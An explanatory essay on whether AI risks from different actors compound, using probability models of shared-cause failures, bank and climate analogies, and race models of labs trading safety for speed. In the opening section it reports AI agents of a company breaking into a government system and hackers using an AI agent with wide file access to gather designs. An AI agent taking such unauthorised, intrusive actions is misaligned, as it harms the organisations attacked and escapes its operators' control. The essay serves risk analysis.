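# Whether AI risks from different actors compound, and whether failure grows as AI spreads

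## What it means for AI risks to compound

Individuals, companies and governments all create risks when they use artificial intelligence (AI). These risks compound if they cause more harm together than they would separately. In a hypothetical case, a foreign government's hackers use AI to invent a recruiter. An engineer at an aerospace supplier asks a chatbot to polish a job application, then sends the fake recruiter a work sample that happens to contain a password. The supplier has given an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, access to nearly all its files. The hackers log in as the engineer and use the agent to collect designs.

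The engineer's slip alone would have exposed one password. The agent's wide access does no damage while only honest staff use it, and the hackers would have worked more slowly without the exposed password or the agent's access. Parts of this story resemble real events. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* that Chinese and North Korean hackers use AI platforms to analyse stolen information, pose as recruiters and spread through networks. A company's AI can also reach a government with no hacker involved. Knox (2026) reported in *Newly uncovered OpenAI attacks put more pressure on global leaders to act* that agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into an Australian government system in June 2026.

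The popular view is much broader than a case like this. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter, sort AI risks into categories and then write that the categories "overlap and amplify each other in practice". At least four claims hide in that view, and they need different evidence:

- Risks add up. Every actor contributes some risk, so the total is larger than any one contribution.
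- Risks share causes. A single fault or event makes several systems fail at once, though none of them affects the others. Engineers call this a common cause.
- Risks worsen each other. One risk raises the probability or the severity of another.
- The total grows with time.

Each of these can be true without the others. If a clinic's AI misreads a scan in Norway and a shop's chatbot leaks an address in Peru, the harms simply add up. If two clinics use the same model and a bad update makes both misread scans on the same morning, the errors share a cause, but neither clinic made the other's error more likely. If AI voice fraud becomes so common that people hang up on a genuine flood warning, the fraud makes the flood deadlier, even though the fraudsters and the warning service share no software. The total risk grows over time if more people use AI and each adds the same small, separate risk.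 It can fall even while risks interact strongly, if defences improve fast enough. The total can also be less than the sum of the separate risks, as when a government uses AI to find and repair software flaws and so lowers the risks that companies run.

Risks interact when one raises or lowers the probability or severity of another. They compound when their interaction makes the total harm larger than the sum of the harms each would cause alone. A cascade, in which a failure spreads from one system to others that depend on it, is easy to mistake for a common cause because several systems fail together in both cases.

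Grey and Segerie's examples illustrate different claims. One claim is that one risk can worsen another. People who misuse AI may corrupt a model's training and so produce misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Another claim is that risks can share a cause. Competitive pressure, which they list among the "risk amplifiers", makes every category of risk more likely, and it would do so even if the categories did not affect one another.

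Two more terms describe how risk changes over time. Accumulation is damage or fragility that carries over from one period to the next, such as a stolen password that nobody changes. The failure rate, which reliability engineers also call the hazard rate, is the chance of failure in the next period, given that none has happened yet. A rising count of AI incidents does not show that either is increasing, because there may just be more AI systems in use.

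### Misuse, accident and structure

By 2019, people usually divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse risk is the possibility that people use AI unethically, most clearly when they intend harm, as when they fake videos to disrupt politics. Accident risk is the possibility that an AI system behaves in unintended ways, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories focus on the last step in a chain of causes. They added structural risk, which arises when a technology changes the environment and incentives under which people make decisions.

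Their illustration is the European railway system before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent reading, this helped cause a war that resulted largely from defensive decisions and uncertainty. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, but the example illustrates how a system could contribute to a war while working as designed and without anyone misusing it.

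AI can change the incentives that states face. For example, it could improve the tracking of missiles and submarines so much that a state fears losing its ability to answer a nuclear attack. That state would then feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis, even if its intentions were defensive and no AI system took part in the fighting. Existing incentives also shape how people build and use AI. After an Uber self-driving car killed a person in early 2018, investigators found that it had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

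Zwetsloot and Dafoe offer a rough test, which is whether the risk would fall much if one person or firm behaved differently. If it wouldn't, the problem is structural, and it is more useful to ask what conditions made the harm likely than what triggered it. Much of the compounding between different kinds of actor would have to be structural, since each actor's choices are part of everybody else's environment. For example, a company that rushes out a military system changes what rival governments think they must match.

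The categories overlap, though. The Uber crash was an accident in its immediate cause, but structural incentives contributed to it, and a prosecutor might have called the decision about the brake negligent. Anyone who lists the crash under two categories has to count the death only once, because double counting would make risks seem to compound even if they didn't. Terms also vary, and what Grey and Segerie call systemic risk overlaps heavily with structural risk, a term Kilian (2024) reserves in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* for the effects of rapidly building AI into industry.

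### Feedback, resilience and two kinds of failure

The car, the engineers, the chief executive and the market together formed a socio-technical system: people, organisations, rules and machines that work together and depend on each other. A banking system is another. Such systems are hard to predict partly because of feedback, an effect that returns to its own cause. Destabilising feedback enlarges a change. Depositors who see others taking out their money take out their own, and the queue outside the bank gets longer. Stabilising feedback shrinks a change, as when losses to fraud lead banks to tighten their checks and fraud falls again. (Mathematicians call destabilising feedback positive and stabilising feedback negative. Neither is good or bad in itself, and stabilising feedback can hold a society in a state it would like to leave.)

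Systems researchers often picture a system's response to shocks as a ball in a valley. A push sends the ball up the slope, and it rolls back. The depth of the valley represents resilience, the system's capacity to absorb a shock and keep working. The ridge is a tipping point, a threshold past which a small further change causes a large shift that is hard to reverse. A push that carries the ball over the ridge sends it down the other side. The picture is crude because real societies do not move along a single line, but it helps explain how shocks accumulate. If the ball settles at the bottom after each push, the pushes accumulate only if each one also makes the valley a little shallower.

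"Systematic" failure is different from "systemic" failure. A systematic failure is built into a design, so every copy fails under the same conditions, and swapping one copy for another does not help. Software bugs are the standard example. According to Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2015), an entry in the international dictionary of electrical engineering, people can reproduce such a failure by deliberately applying those conditions. Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014) adds that only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or something similar removes it. Random failures, by contrast, come from causes such as wear or a tired operator. According to IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, from a glossary for the drilling industry, no one can say for certain when one will happen, but their rate may be predictable.

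A systemic failure is the breakdown of a whole system, rather than of some of its parts. Examining the parts alone may not reveal it. IADC Lexicon's *Systemic Failure* gives the example of a valve that will not close, which is dangerous if the valve belongs to a safety system that has to close it and otherwise does not matter. The glossary also warns against confusing "systemic" with "systematic". *What Is Systemic Risk* (Kaufman and Scott, 2003), a paper on banking, has a page heading misprinted as "What is systematic risk?"

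All copies of an AI model share one design, so a systematic failure in the model is a common cause of trouble for everyone who uses it. But a systematic failure need not be systemic. If a thousand shop chatbots give the same wrong opening hours, they have failed systematically without disrupting the economy. A bank run is systemic because it can bring down a whole banking system, even if every computer in it works perfectly.

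### Hazard, vulnerability, amplification and latent risk

Disaster researchers commonly treat risk as a product of several factors. Mark, Holder and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding polycrisis*, write it as

risk = causal factor × vulnerability × exposure

and explain it with a bridge. Strong wind is a causal factor, often called a hazard. The bridge is vulnerable if such wind would damage it, and it is exposed if it stands where such winds blow. A bridge that a tornado would wreck is still at low risk in a place that tornadoes rarely visit.

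Risks from different actors can compound because the formula multiplies hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Suppose all three equal 1, so the risk is also 1. If one actor doubles the hazard, the risk rises to 2, as it would if another actor doubled the vulnerability instead. If both happen, the risk rises to 4, whereas adding the two increases would give 3. Multiplication also favours defence, because halving a vulnerability halves the risk from every hazard that exploits it. But the formula is more useful for thinking about risk than for measuring it. Mark and colleagues concede that vulnerability and exposure are harder to locate and quantify in an interconnected system than in a bridge.

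Researchers who study global catastrophic risk, with the death of a tenth of humanity as a rough threshold, have a related account with four parts. A hazard is an event or process that could directly cause the harm. A system's vulnerability determines how large a catastrophe a given hazard produces. Amplification is the process by which a hazard's effects grow well beyond its direct impact. In March 2021, for example, a single container ship, the *Ever Given*, blocked the Suez Canal, which cost billions of dollars in lost trade. Latent risk is dormant under present conditions but becomes active under others. For instance, spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere might cool the planet, but it would create a risk of very rapid warming if the spraying suddenly stopped.

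In the aerospace supplier's case, the hackers are the hazard, the agent's wide access is a vulnerability, and the agent's speed in searching every file amplifies the theft. If the supplier has also let go of the people who could do the agent's work by hand, it carries a latent risk that nobody will notice until the agent has to be switched off. A list of threats would include the hackers but omit the supplier because it attacked no one, even though it contributed a good deal to the risk. The four parts sort the contributions to a risk but do not measure its size.

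### From bank failures to AI

Economists and bank regulators studied these questions long before they came up for AI. Kaufman and Scott describe systemic risk as the risk of a breakdown in an entire system, shown by most of its parts moving together. They found that writers used the term in three ways. Some meant a big shock that hits the whole economy at once. Others meant a chain of failures, in which Bank A defaults on Bank B, whose losses exceed its capital, so B defaults on Bank C. A third group meant that one bank's failure leads depositors to examine similar banks and withdraw their money while they work out which are sound.

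Kaufman and Scott concluded that there was little if any evidence of one American bank's insolvency directly causing that of sound ones. When Continental Illinois, the seventh-largest bank in the United States, failed in 1984, nearly 2,300 other banks had deposits with it or had lent to it. The government covered their losses. Congressional staff calculated that without this protection, no banks would have become insolvent if creditors had lost ten cents on the dollar, and 27 would have if creditors had lost sixty cents, more than ten times the estimated loss.

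Four years later a global financial crisis began. In 2011 Haldane and May, in *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems*, used simplified models to compare how trouble spreads between banks. Losses on loans between banks shrink as they spread, because each failed bank's creditors divide them, which fits the Continental Illinois calculation. Losses from falling asset prices grow as more banks fail. The reassuring evidence about dominoes was sound for loans between banks but did not cover falling asset prices.

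Haldane and May also showed how a step that protects each bank can make them all more likely to fail together. Take *N* banks and *N* unrelated kinds of asset, each with a small chance *ε* of falling far enough to ruin a bank that holds nothing else. If every bank holds a different asset, each fails with probability *ε*, and all fail together with probability *ε*<sup>*N*</sup>. If every bank holds an equal slice of everything, they either all fail together, with probability *N*<sup>*N*</sup>*ε*<sup>*N*</sup>/*N*!, or not at all. With three banks and a 1% chance per asset, spreading the holdings cuts each bank's risk from 1 in 100 to 4.5 in a million, but raises the risk of total collapse from 1 in a million to 4.5 in a million. On these numbers, spreading the holdings does more harm than good only if a total collapse is more than 8,000 times as bad as a single failure. The case for spreading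 them is weaker if the assets tend to fall together.

The word "polycrisis" took the idea beyond finance. It means several crises with entangled causes, which together do more harm than they would separately. The theorists Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern coined it in the 1990s, and Jean-Claude Juncker, as president of the European Commission, applied it to Europe's troubles over migration, finance and Brexit. By the Davos meeting of January 2023 it was a buzzword. Critics, as summarised by Mark and colleagues, reply that people tend to see connections between weakly related events, and that crises often lead to new solutions and closer cooperation. Both objections apply to AI. A run of bad news in one month can look like a pattern, and one incident may prompt repairs that prevent the next.

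Two philosophers have since developed versions of the idea for AI. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that smaller AI disruptions could weaken society's resilience until some trigger causes a collapse. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, argues that AI's harms could become catastrophic by interacting. Both are concerned with existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Bales considers the two arguments complementary and claims only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to deserve further study.

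## Adding up, shared causes and interaction

Checking Bales's claim that AI's harms would compound requires an estimate of what they would add up to if they didn't interact. In simple cases, probability theory gives an exact answer.

Imagine a town with three AI programs that give medical advice. The public health service runs one, an insurance company runs another, and a retired nurse runs the third as a free app. In any winter, each program may break down for the whole flu season. The chance is 2% for the health service's program, 3% for the insurer's and 5% for the nurse's. (All the numbers about the town are invented.)

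### Independent failures

Suppose first that the breakdowns are independent, so that news of one does not change the chance of another. The chance that all three programs survive the winter is then the product of their separate chances of surviving, and the chance of at least one failure is whatever remains:

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>3</sub>)

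The chance that at least one of the town's three programs fails in a winter is 1 − 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95, or 9.7%. That is slightly below the 10% from adding the three chances, because adding counts a winter with two failures twice. All three programs fail in 0.02 × 0.03 × 0.05 = 0.003% of winters, about one in 33,000.

The formula also implies that at least one failure becomes almost certain once there are enough actors, which is the least controversial part of the popular view. If a hundred independent programs each have a 1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. With a thousand programs, it is more than 99.9%.

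If each breakdown costs the town 1 unit of money and the costs add, the expected loss per winter, meaning the average over a very large number of winters, is 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.10 units. This holds whether or not the breakdowns are independent. Over 10,000 winters, the health service's program fails about 200 times, the insurer's about 300 times and the nurse's about 500 times, for a total cost of about 1,000 units. If the breakdowns cluster, the town has more winters with several breakdowns and more with none, but the total stays the same.

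Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use this identity to argue that the risk of a connected system need not differ from the sum of its parts' risks. For this to hold, the losses must be in the same units, cover the same period and be counted only once. Each part's expected loss must also be its expected loss within the connected system, since one failure may change how much loss another causes.

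That last condition resolves the apparent contradiction with Bales. If a breakdown at the insurer sends patients to the nurse's app and overloads it, the app's expected loss goes up. The new total still equals the sum of the new expected losses, as Sienicki and Sienicki require, but it exceeds the sum of the losses each program would cause alone, which is Bales's baseline. That baseline is more useful for judging whether risks compound. The identity is still useful for avoiding the common mistake of concluding that average harm must be higher just because failures are correlated.

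The identity applies only to totals that are sums. Sienicki and Sienicki also give a general version in which the total loss can be any function of the disturbances and the dependencies between them. In that version, correlation can matter a great deal. They add that expected loss differs from the probability of a particular catastrophe, so a result about one does not carry over to the other.

Adding up risks requires common units, which are hard to find for AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a three-round survey of 272 experts, classed losses of $100 million to $10 billion as severe and losses above $100 billion as catastrophic, so a $50 billion loss fell into neither class. Possible harm to AI systems themselves did not fit the survey's scale of harms. Ratings like these can help rank risks, but they can't be added together.

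### A shared cause

Suppose next that all three programs rent the same AI model from one supplier, and that in 1% of winters the supplier withdraws it. All three then fail together from a common cause. To isolate the effect of sharing, we keep each program's overall chance of failure the same as before. The supplier now accounts for 1 of the health service's 2 percentage points of risk, 1 of the insurer's 3 and 1 of the nurse's 5.

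If *c* is the chance of the shared cause, then in the other winters each program fails independently with probability

*q*<sub>i</sub> = (*p*<sub>i</sub> − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

which comes to 1.01%, 2.02% and 4.04%. The two chances that matter are

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − *c*)(1 − *q*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *q*<sub>2</sub>)(1 − *q*<sub>3</sub>)

P(all three fail) = *c* + (1 − *c*) *q*<sub>1</sub>*q*<sub>2</sub>*q*<sub>3</sub>

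| Programs that fail in a winter | Independent | With a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 92.1% |
| One | 9.4% | 6.7% |
| Two | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| All three | 0.003% | 1.0% |
| At least one | 9.7% | 7.9% |

The same number of breakdowns now falls in fewer winters, but total failure has become more than 300 times as likely. A town council that judged safety by the number of quiet winters would conclude that the town had become safer.

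Whether they have depends on what a total failure costs. While one program works, patients can switch to it. With none, some people who need a doctor stay at home. Let one failure cost 1, two cost 2, and all three cost 10 instead of 3. Then

expected loss = 0.10 + 7 × P(all three fail)

which is 0.10 with independent failures and 0.17 with the shared cause. The loss rises by 70% although no program has become less reliable.

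The result depends heavily on the loss of 10 assigned to total failure. If that loss is 3, the shared cause makes no difference to the average. If it is 1,000, the shared cause raises the expected loss from 0.13 to about 10, and almost nothing matters except the chance of total failure, which is why people who worry about catastrophe care so much about shared causes. A shared cause is dangerous when the parts serve as each other's backup, but it can help in other systems. If the town had a single advice service that needed all three programs to run, any number of breakdowns would cause the same loss of 1 unit, and the shared cause would lower the expected loss from 0.097 to 0.079.

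The three programs cannot all fail together more often than the most reliable one fails. So as long as their separate chances of failure stay at 2%, 3% and 5%, the expected loss cannot exceed 0.24, however the failures depend on one another.

In practice, the programs' separate chances of failure change when they share a supplier. If the supplier's 1% comes on top of the programs' existing faults, at least one program fails in 10.6% of winters and the expected loss is 0.20. About 0.03 of that increase comes from extra breakdowns and 0.07 from their coincidence. But the programs' operators may rent the supplier's model because it is better than anything they could build. If it removed every other fault, the town would have trouble in only 1% of winters, though every program would then fail at once, and the expected loss would be back at 0.10. Whether many organisations are worse off for depending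 on one AI supplier therefore depends on how much reliability they gained from it and how much harm a joint failure would do.

Safety engineers routinely use models of this sort. The simplest is the beta-factor model, named after beta, the share of a component's failures that comes from the shared cause. According to the textbook *Risk Assessment*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 suggests using it to calculate how likely a safety system is to fail when needed. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page from a software manual, states the main assumption, that every component in the group fails when the shared cause occurs. This assumption is reasonable when a supplier withdraws an AI model, but it exaggerates the effect of a bad update that harms only some of the people who install it.

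### One failure changes another

Programs from separate suppliers can still interact. For example, if the health service's program fails, its patients might crowd into the insurer's program, raising that program's chance of breaking down that winter from 3% to 30%.

The chance of at least one failure stays at 9.7%, because an overload happens only after a first breakdown. The chance that all three fail rises tenfold, to 0.03%. The expected loss rises by only about 7%, because the link matters only in the 2% of winters when the health service's program fails. Even a very strong link can add little to the expected loss if its trigger is rare. If the health service's breakdown always caused both other programs to fail, the expected loss would reach 0.28. That is above the ceiling of 0.24, which no longer applies because the interaction has raised the other programs' own chances of failing.

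Interactions can also reduce risk. *Risk Assessment* distinguishes positive dependency, in which one component's failure makes another's more likely, from negative dependency, in which it makes another's less likely. Suppose a breakdown at the health service prompts the insurer and the nurse to check their programs, and this halves their chances of failing that winter. The expected loss falls only from 0.100 to 0.099, again because the trigger is rare, although a repair that lasts for years would bring a larger benefit.

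Reducing the harm from a joint failure lowers the expected loss much more. With the shared supplier in place, an agreement to staff an emergency phone line might reduce the harm from 10 to 4 when every program fails. The expected loss would then drop from 0.17 to 0.11 without anyone making a program more reliable.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a report on AI and global security, gives a real example of a helpful interaction. Polio vaccination made people less susceptible, and it also shrank the threat because the virus had fewer people to spread through. Bales sets such benefits aside to study how things could go badly wrong. That is reasonable when building a worst case, but the argument therefore cannot establish whether AI's interactions do more harm than good.

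### Compound events in the climate

Climate researchers have worked on a similar problem with far better data. Zscheischler, Martius and colleagues (2020), in *A typology of compound climate and weather events*, sort combinations of hazards into four types:

- In a preconditioned event, an earlier condition makes a hazard worse. Heavy rain does more damage when it falls on snow. In 2010 an unusually warm spring in the northeastern United States brought maple leaves out early, and a frost in May killed many of them.
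- In a multivariate event, several hazards strike one place at about the same time. A single low-pressure system can swell a river with rain while it drives a storm surge up the coast.
- In a temporally compounding event, hazards follow one another in the same place, as when repeated heavy rain filled Lake Maggiore until it flooded.
- In a spatially compounding event, hazards in several connected regions contribute to one impact. El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, can bring drought to North America, northeastern Brazil and South Africa, and maize harvests fail together.

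The types describe how hazards line up in time and place, so they do not correspond one to one with adding, sharing a cause and interacting. The maize failures share a cause but do not at first interact, since a drought in Brazil does not dry out South Africa. Their combined harm is high, as in the town, because buyers who lose one harvest cannot turn to the others. If governments then ban exports to protect their own food supply, one country's bad harvest worsens another's shortage, and the failures interact as well as sharing a cause. The warm spring and the frost interacted from the start. So did the hackers and the agent in the aerospace supplier's case, where the agent's wide access was the precondition.

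Hot summers are often dry, and it is hard to tell whether this comes from a shared cause or an interaction. A weather pattern with clear skies can cause both heat and drought, but dry soil also heats the air above it because less of the sun's energy goes into evaporation. In a paper that Zscheischler and colleagues reproduce in part, Berg and colleagues (2015) describe how earlier researchers tried to separate the two mechanisms by switching off the land surface's influence on the air in a climate model. The link between hot and dry summers almost disappeared, which pointed to an interaction. Berg and colleagues did not think one model could settle whether the soil explained the whole link, and set out to repeat the test with several.

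### Telling the cases apart

Correlation alone cannot distinguish a shared cause from an interaction. In the town with the shared supplier, the insurer's program fails in 3% of winters overall, but in 51% of the winters in which the health service's program fails. The supplier causes this correlation, though an investigator who saw only those two figures might well conclude that failure spreads from one program to the other. Making the health service's program perfectly reliable would therefore leave the insurer's chance of failure at 3%. If patients were overloading the insurer when the health service's program failed, the same repair would help both.

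It is easier to rule out independence than to rule out a shared cause. In a hundred winters, the chance of seeing at least one total failure is 0.3% if the programs are independent and 63% if they share the supplier. One total failure would therefore be strong evidence against independence. A century without one would be much weaker evidence against a shared cause, because programs that share the supplier would still have a 37% chance of getting through it without a total failure. Nobody has a hundred years of records on AI. Observing a hundred towns for one winter could substitute for them, but only if the towns use different suppliers. If all the towns rent the same model, their results amount to little more than a single observation.

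Nuclear engineers have records of this kind. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, describe how researchers at Idaho National Laboratory and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimate joint failures from a database of events at American reactors. For a group of *m* components that back each other up, they count *n*<sub>k</sub>, the number of events in which exactly *k* of them failed from the same cause, and calculate

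*α*<sub>k</sub> = *n*<sub>k</sub> / (*n*<sub>1</sub> + *n*<sub>2</sub> + … + *n*<sub>m</sub>)

In the town with the shared supplier, *α*<sub>3</sub> would be about one in eight. For one class of failure in motor-driven pumps, the engineers estimate *α*<sub>2</sub> at about 1.1%, or 3.5% when they count only failures with environmental causes such as fire, vibration or debris.

The database records why each component failed, so analysts can distinguish mechanisms that look alike in the totals. One code covers failures caused by the state of another component, such as a diesel generator that stops because its fuel tank is empty. Ma and colleagues also separate two problems with digital control systems. The first, in which redundant copies of the software fail together, is a common-cause failure in the usual sense. In the second, one control system fails and disables the equipment it controls,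 and analysts should include that dependency in the model of the plant rather than estimate it as a percentage. An AI incident database would similarly need to record which model and version each organisation used, who relied on whose output, and when each failure began. The order of events is useful evidence, but it cannot prove that one failure caused another, since a shared cause can reach one organisation before another.

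Common-cause events have become rare even in the nuclear industry, which is good for safety but makes their rates harder to estimate. Reactors had 164 in the five years from 1997 to 2001 and only 13 in the four years from 2017 to 2020, two of which disabled a whole group of components. Borrowing figures from elsewhere is also risky. The engineers' starting estimates for strainers, which filter debris out of water, are two to three times higher than the average for all components, while those for pumps and generators are 40% to 70% lower. Estimates that differ this much between components in the same power plant are unlikely to be a good guide to chatbots.

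When counts of joint failures are lacking, it can help to test whether one event improves predictions of another. Bevacqua, De Michele and colleagues, in *Guidelines for Studying Diverse Types of Compound Weather and Climate Events* (2021), tested whether spring weather helps to predict which summers will damage plants. Using weather records and satellite measurements of leaf cover from 1981 to 2018, they compared a model that included only summer heat and rain with one that also included spring sunshine. Adding spring sunshine significantly improved predictions for cropland but not for forests. In a very dry summer, the chance of extremely poor leaf growth on cropland was about 10% after an ordinary spring and 30% after an exceptionally sunny one. The researchers think sunny springs use up soil moisture, but they could not fully separate this from the effect of low spring rainfall. A similar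 test for AI would check whether knowing about one company's failure improves a forecast of another's, beyond what the second company's own record shows. An improvement would show that the failures are related, but it would not explain how.

The best evidence would come from changing one thing at a time. If joint breakdowns stop when the insurer turns away the health service's patients, the programs were interacting. If they continue after that and stop only when the programs move to different suppliers, the supplier was the common cause. Companies often change suppliers and cut connections for their own reasons, so some of these experiments must already have happened without anyone recording the results.

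### Invented multipliers

Research on AI risk mostly lacks such data. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists modelling interdependencies as an unsolved problem and notes that historical records are scarce. Asking experts is a partial substitute, but the number of questions grows fast when they cover combinations of risks. The experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* were already asked about 24 risks under two scenarios of severity, and about six types of actor and 14 sectors. Asking about every pair of those risks would have added 276 questions, and asking about groups of three would have added more.

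*CORTEX* (2025), a scoring system for the risks of AI in use, has a constant *k* that makes scores rise more steeply for risks that are already high. Values of 4 or 5 make the score more sensitive to what the paper calls compounding risk, and higher values are meant for fields with little appetite for risk, such as healthcare and self-driving cars. This may be a sensible way to express how much a hospital minds a bad outcome, but a high score cannot be evidence that risks compound, because *k* is not based on how often the hospital's systems fail together.

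The choice of formula can also create or hide compounding. Suppose two factors each multiply the odds of a disaster by ten, in a model with no interaction term. From a starting chance of 1%, either factor alone raises the chance to 9%, and both together raise it to 50%. Adding the two separate increases would give only 17%, so the factors seem to compound strongly. In the same model, from a starting chance of 50%, either factor alone gives 91% and both give 99%, so the joint increase is much smaller than the sum of the separate ones. Sienicki and Sienicki use a formula of this family to illustrate how risks might interact. They warn that a positive interaction term in it does not guarantee a positive interaction in the result, and they say that nobody has fitted its coefficients to data. The crop model of Bevacqua and colleagues belongs to the same family, but its coefficients come from 38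 years of observations.

Multiplying has a similar built-in effect. The Federation of American Scientists uses a version of the disaster researchers' formula that multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequence, but cautions that it is "not a literal equation". Attackers adapt to defences, so halving the vulnerability may not halve the risk. A product is also zero whenever any factor is zero, and Sienicki and Sienicki point out that this assumption needs a separate argument for each route to harm. An AI system without direct access to outside tools might score zero for access, yet it can still do damage through people who act on its advice.

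An analyst without data on joint failures can still show how much the expected loss depends on the missing probability. If the chance that the town's supplier withdraws its model is 0.1%, the expected loss is 0.107, and if it is 1%, the expected loss is 0.17. A council could compare that range with the price of a second supplier.

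## How individuals, companies and governments raise or lower each other's risk

A second supplier would protect the town from losing all its medical programs at once, but it would also compete with the first. A supplier that fears losing the town's business might release its next model before it finishes testing it. Companies, governments and individuals affect each other's risks long before anything fails, because each reacts to what the others do. Some of these reactions raise the total risk and some lower it.

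### A race between companies

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and *µ*. Each team also chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

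A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger *µ* is, the more skill matters compared with risk-taking, because a team can rarely close a wide gap in capability by skimping on safety.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that trims its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win. The price is an extra chance *ε* of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases that it would have won anyway. Trimming stops paying when *se*/*µ* equals 1/*n*, which gives

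*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

P(disaster) = 1 − *µ*/(*en*)

as long as *µ* is smaller than *en*. If it is larger, every team takes full precautions. The outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by departing alone.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everybody's. With *µ* = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

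| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them both raise the risk. The extra risk from adding teams comes entirely from interaction, because each team's corner-cutting gives the others a reason to cut corners too. Adding teams doesn't add AIs that might fail, since only one gets built however many teams compete.

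Teams' knowledge of each other's capabilities also raises the risk, which surprised the researchers. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader sets its safety at its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, *e*, so it takes less care when a rival is close. More teams usually raise the risk, but they can lower it when each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take risks and a weak team seldom wins against many others. With *µ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

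The model makes the strong assumptions that every team chooses its level of safety once and cannot react to the others later, that a single winner takes everything, and that precautions always slow a team down. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that it also assumes a disaster hurts all the firms equally. The model has no customers who might prefer a safer product, and no courts or regulators.

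### Rivals who can watch each other

The results change if firms can adjust their speed as they go. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can race, slow down or stop at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, a fraction of the firms' top speed, and the danger begins when the leading firm's AI gets ahead of that research. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

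If both firms race, their profits grow at a rate of *α* − *β*, where *α* is the effect of a firm's own progress and *β* is the damage from its rival's. If both keep pace with safety research, profits grow at only *g*(*α* − *β*), but there is no danger. Keeping pace pays each firm at least as well as racing if

*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)

where *λ* is, roughly, the yearly rate of disaster while both firms race. If racing made profits grow by 10% a year and keeping pace made them grow by 5%, restraint would pay better once the danger of racing exceeded 5% a year.

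That does not guarantee restraint. When the danger is low, the firms race. When it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium. In between, racing and restraint are both equilibria, so each firm does what it expects the other to do. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes two executives who described something like this middle case in January 2026. Asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered "I think so". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of Claude, said he would prefer that too but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

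In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, hidden progress makes restraint harder because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, find that knowing how close a rival is makes a race more dangerous. The results differ because firms in the first model can respond when a rival breaks a truce, while teams in the second can't respond to what a rival does next. Still, more openness is not always better. In *Racing to Ruin*, where stopping is permanent, somewhat faster detection can tempt each of two firms to wait for the other to stop first if they trust each other only moderately. Very fast detection removes this problem.

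*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes a race between three labs, using illustrative numbers rather than estimates. In this scenario, the labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% risk of catastrophe during that time. They hurry because each lab wants the commercial prize for leading, and because each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, since the rest falls on the other two.

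| Incentives at work | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Neither | 6% |
| Uncounted danger only | 12% |
| Prize only | 33% |
| Both | 75% |

Adding the two separate increases to the 6% would give only 39%, so the incentives compound. A lab that ignores two thirds of the danger in effect triples the weight it gives to every gain from speed, including its better odds of winning the prize. But the size of the effect depends on the scenario. Gan set the strength of the contest to make the labs race at the assumed speed, so the model is not evidence that real labs race this hard.

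The model is more useful for comparing policies. If one lab slows to the pace that would suit all three, its rivals cut the share of computing power they spend on making AI more capable from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. That drop is about 27% of what a rule binding all three labs would achieve.

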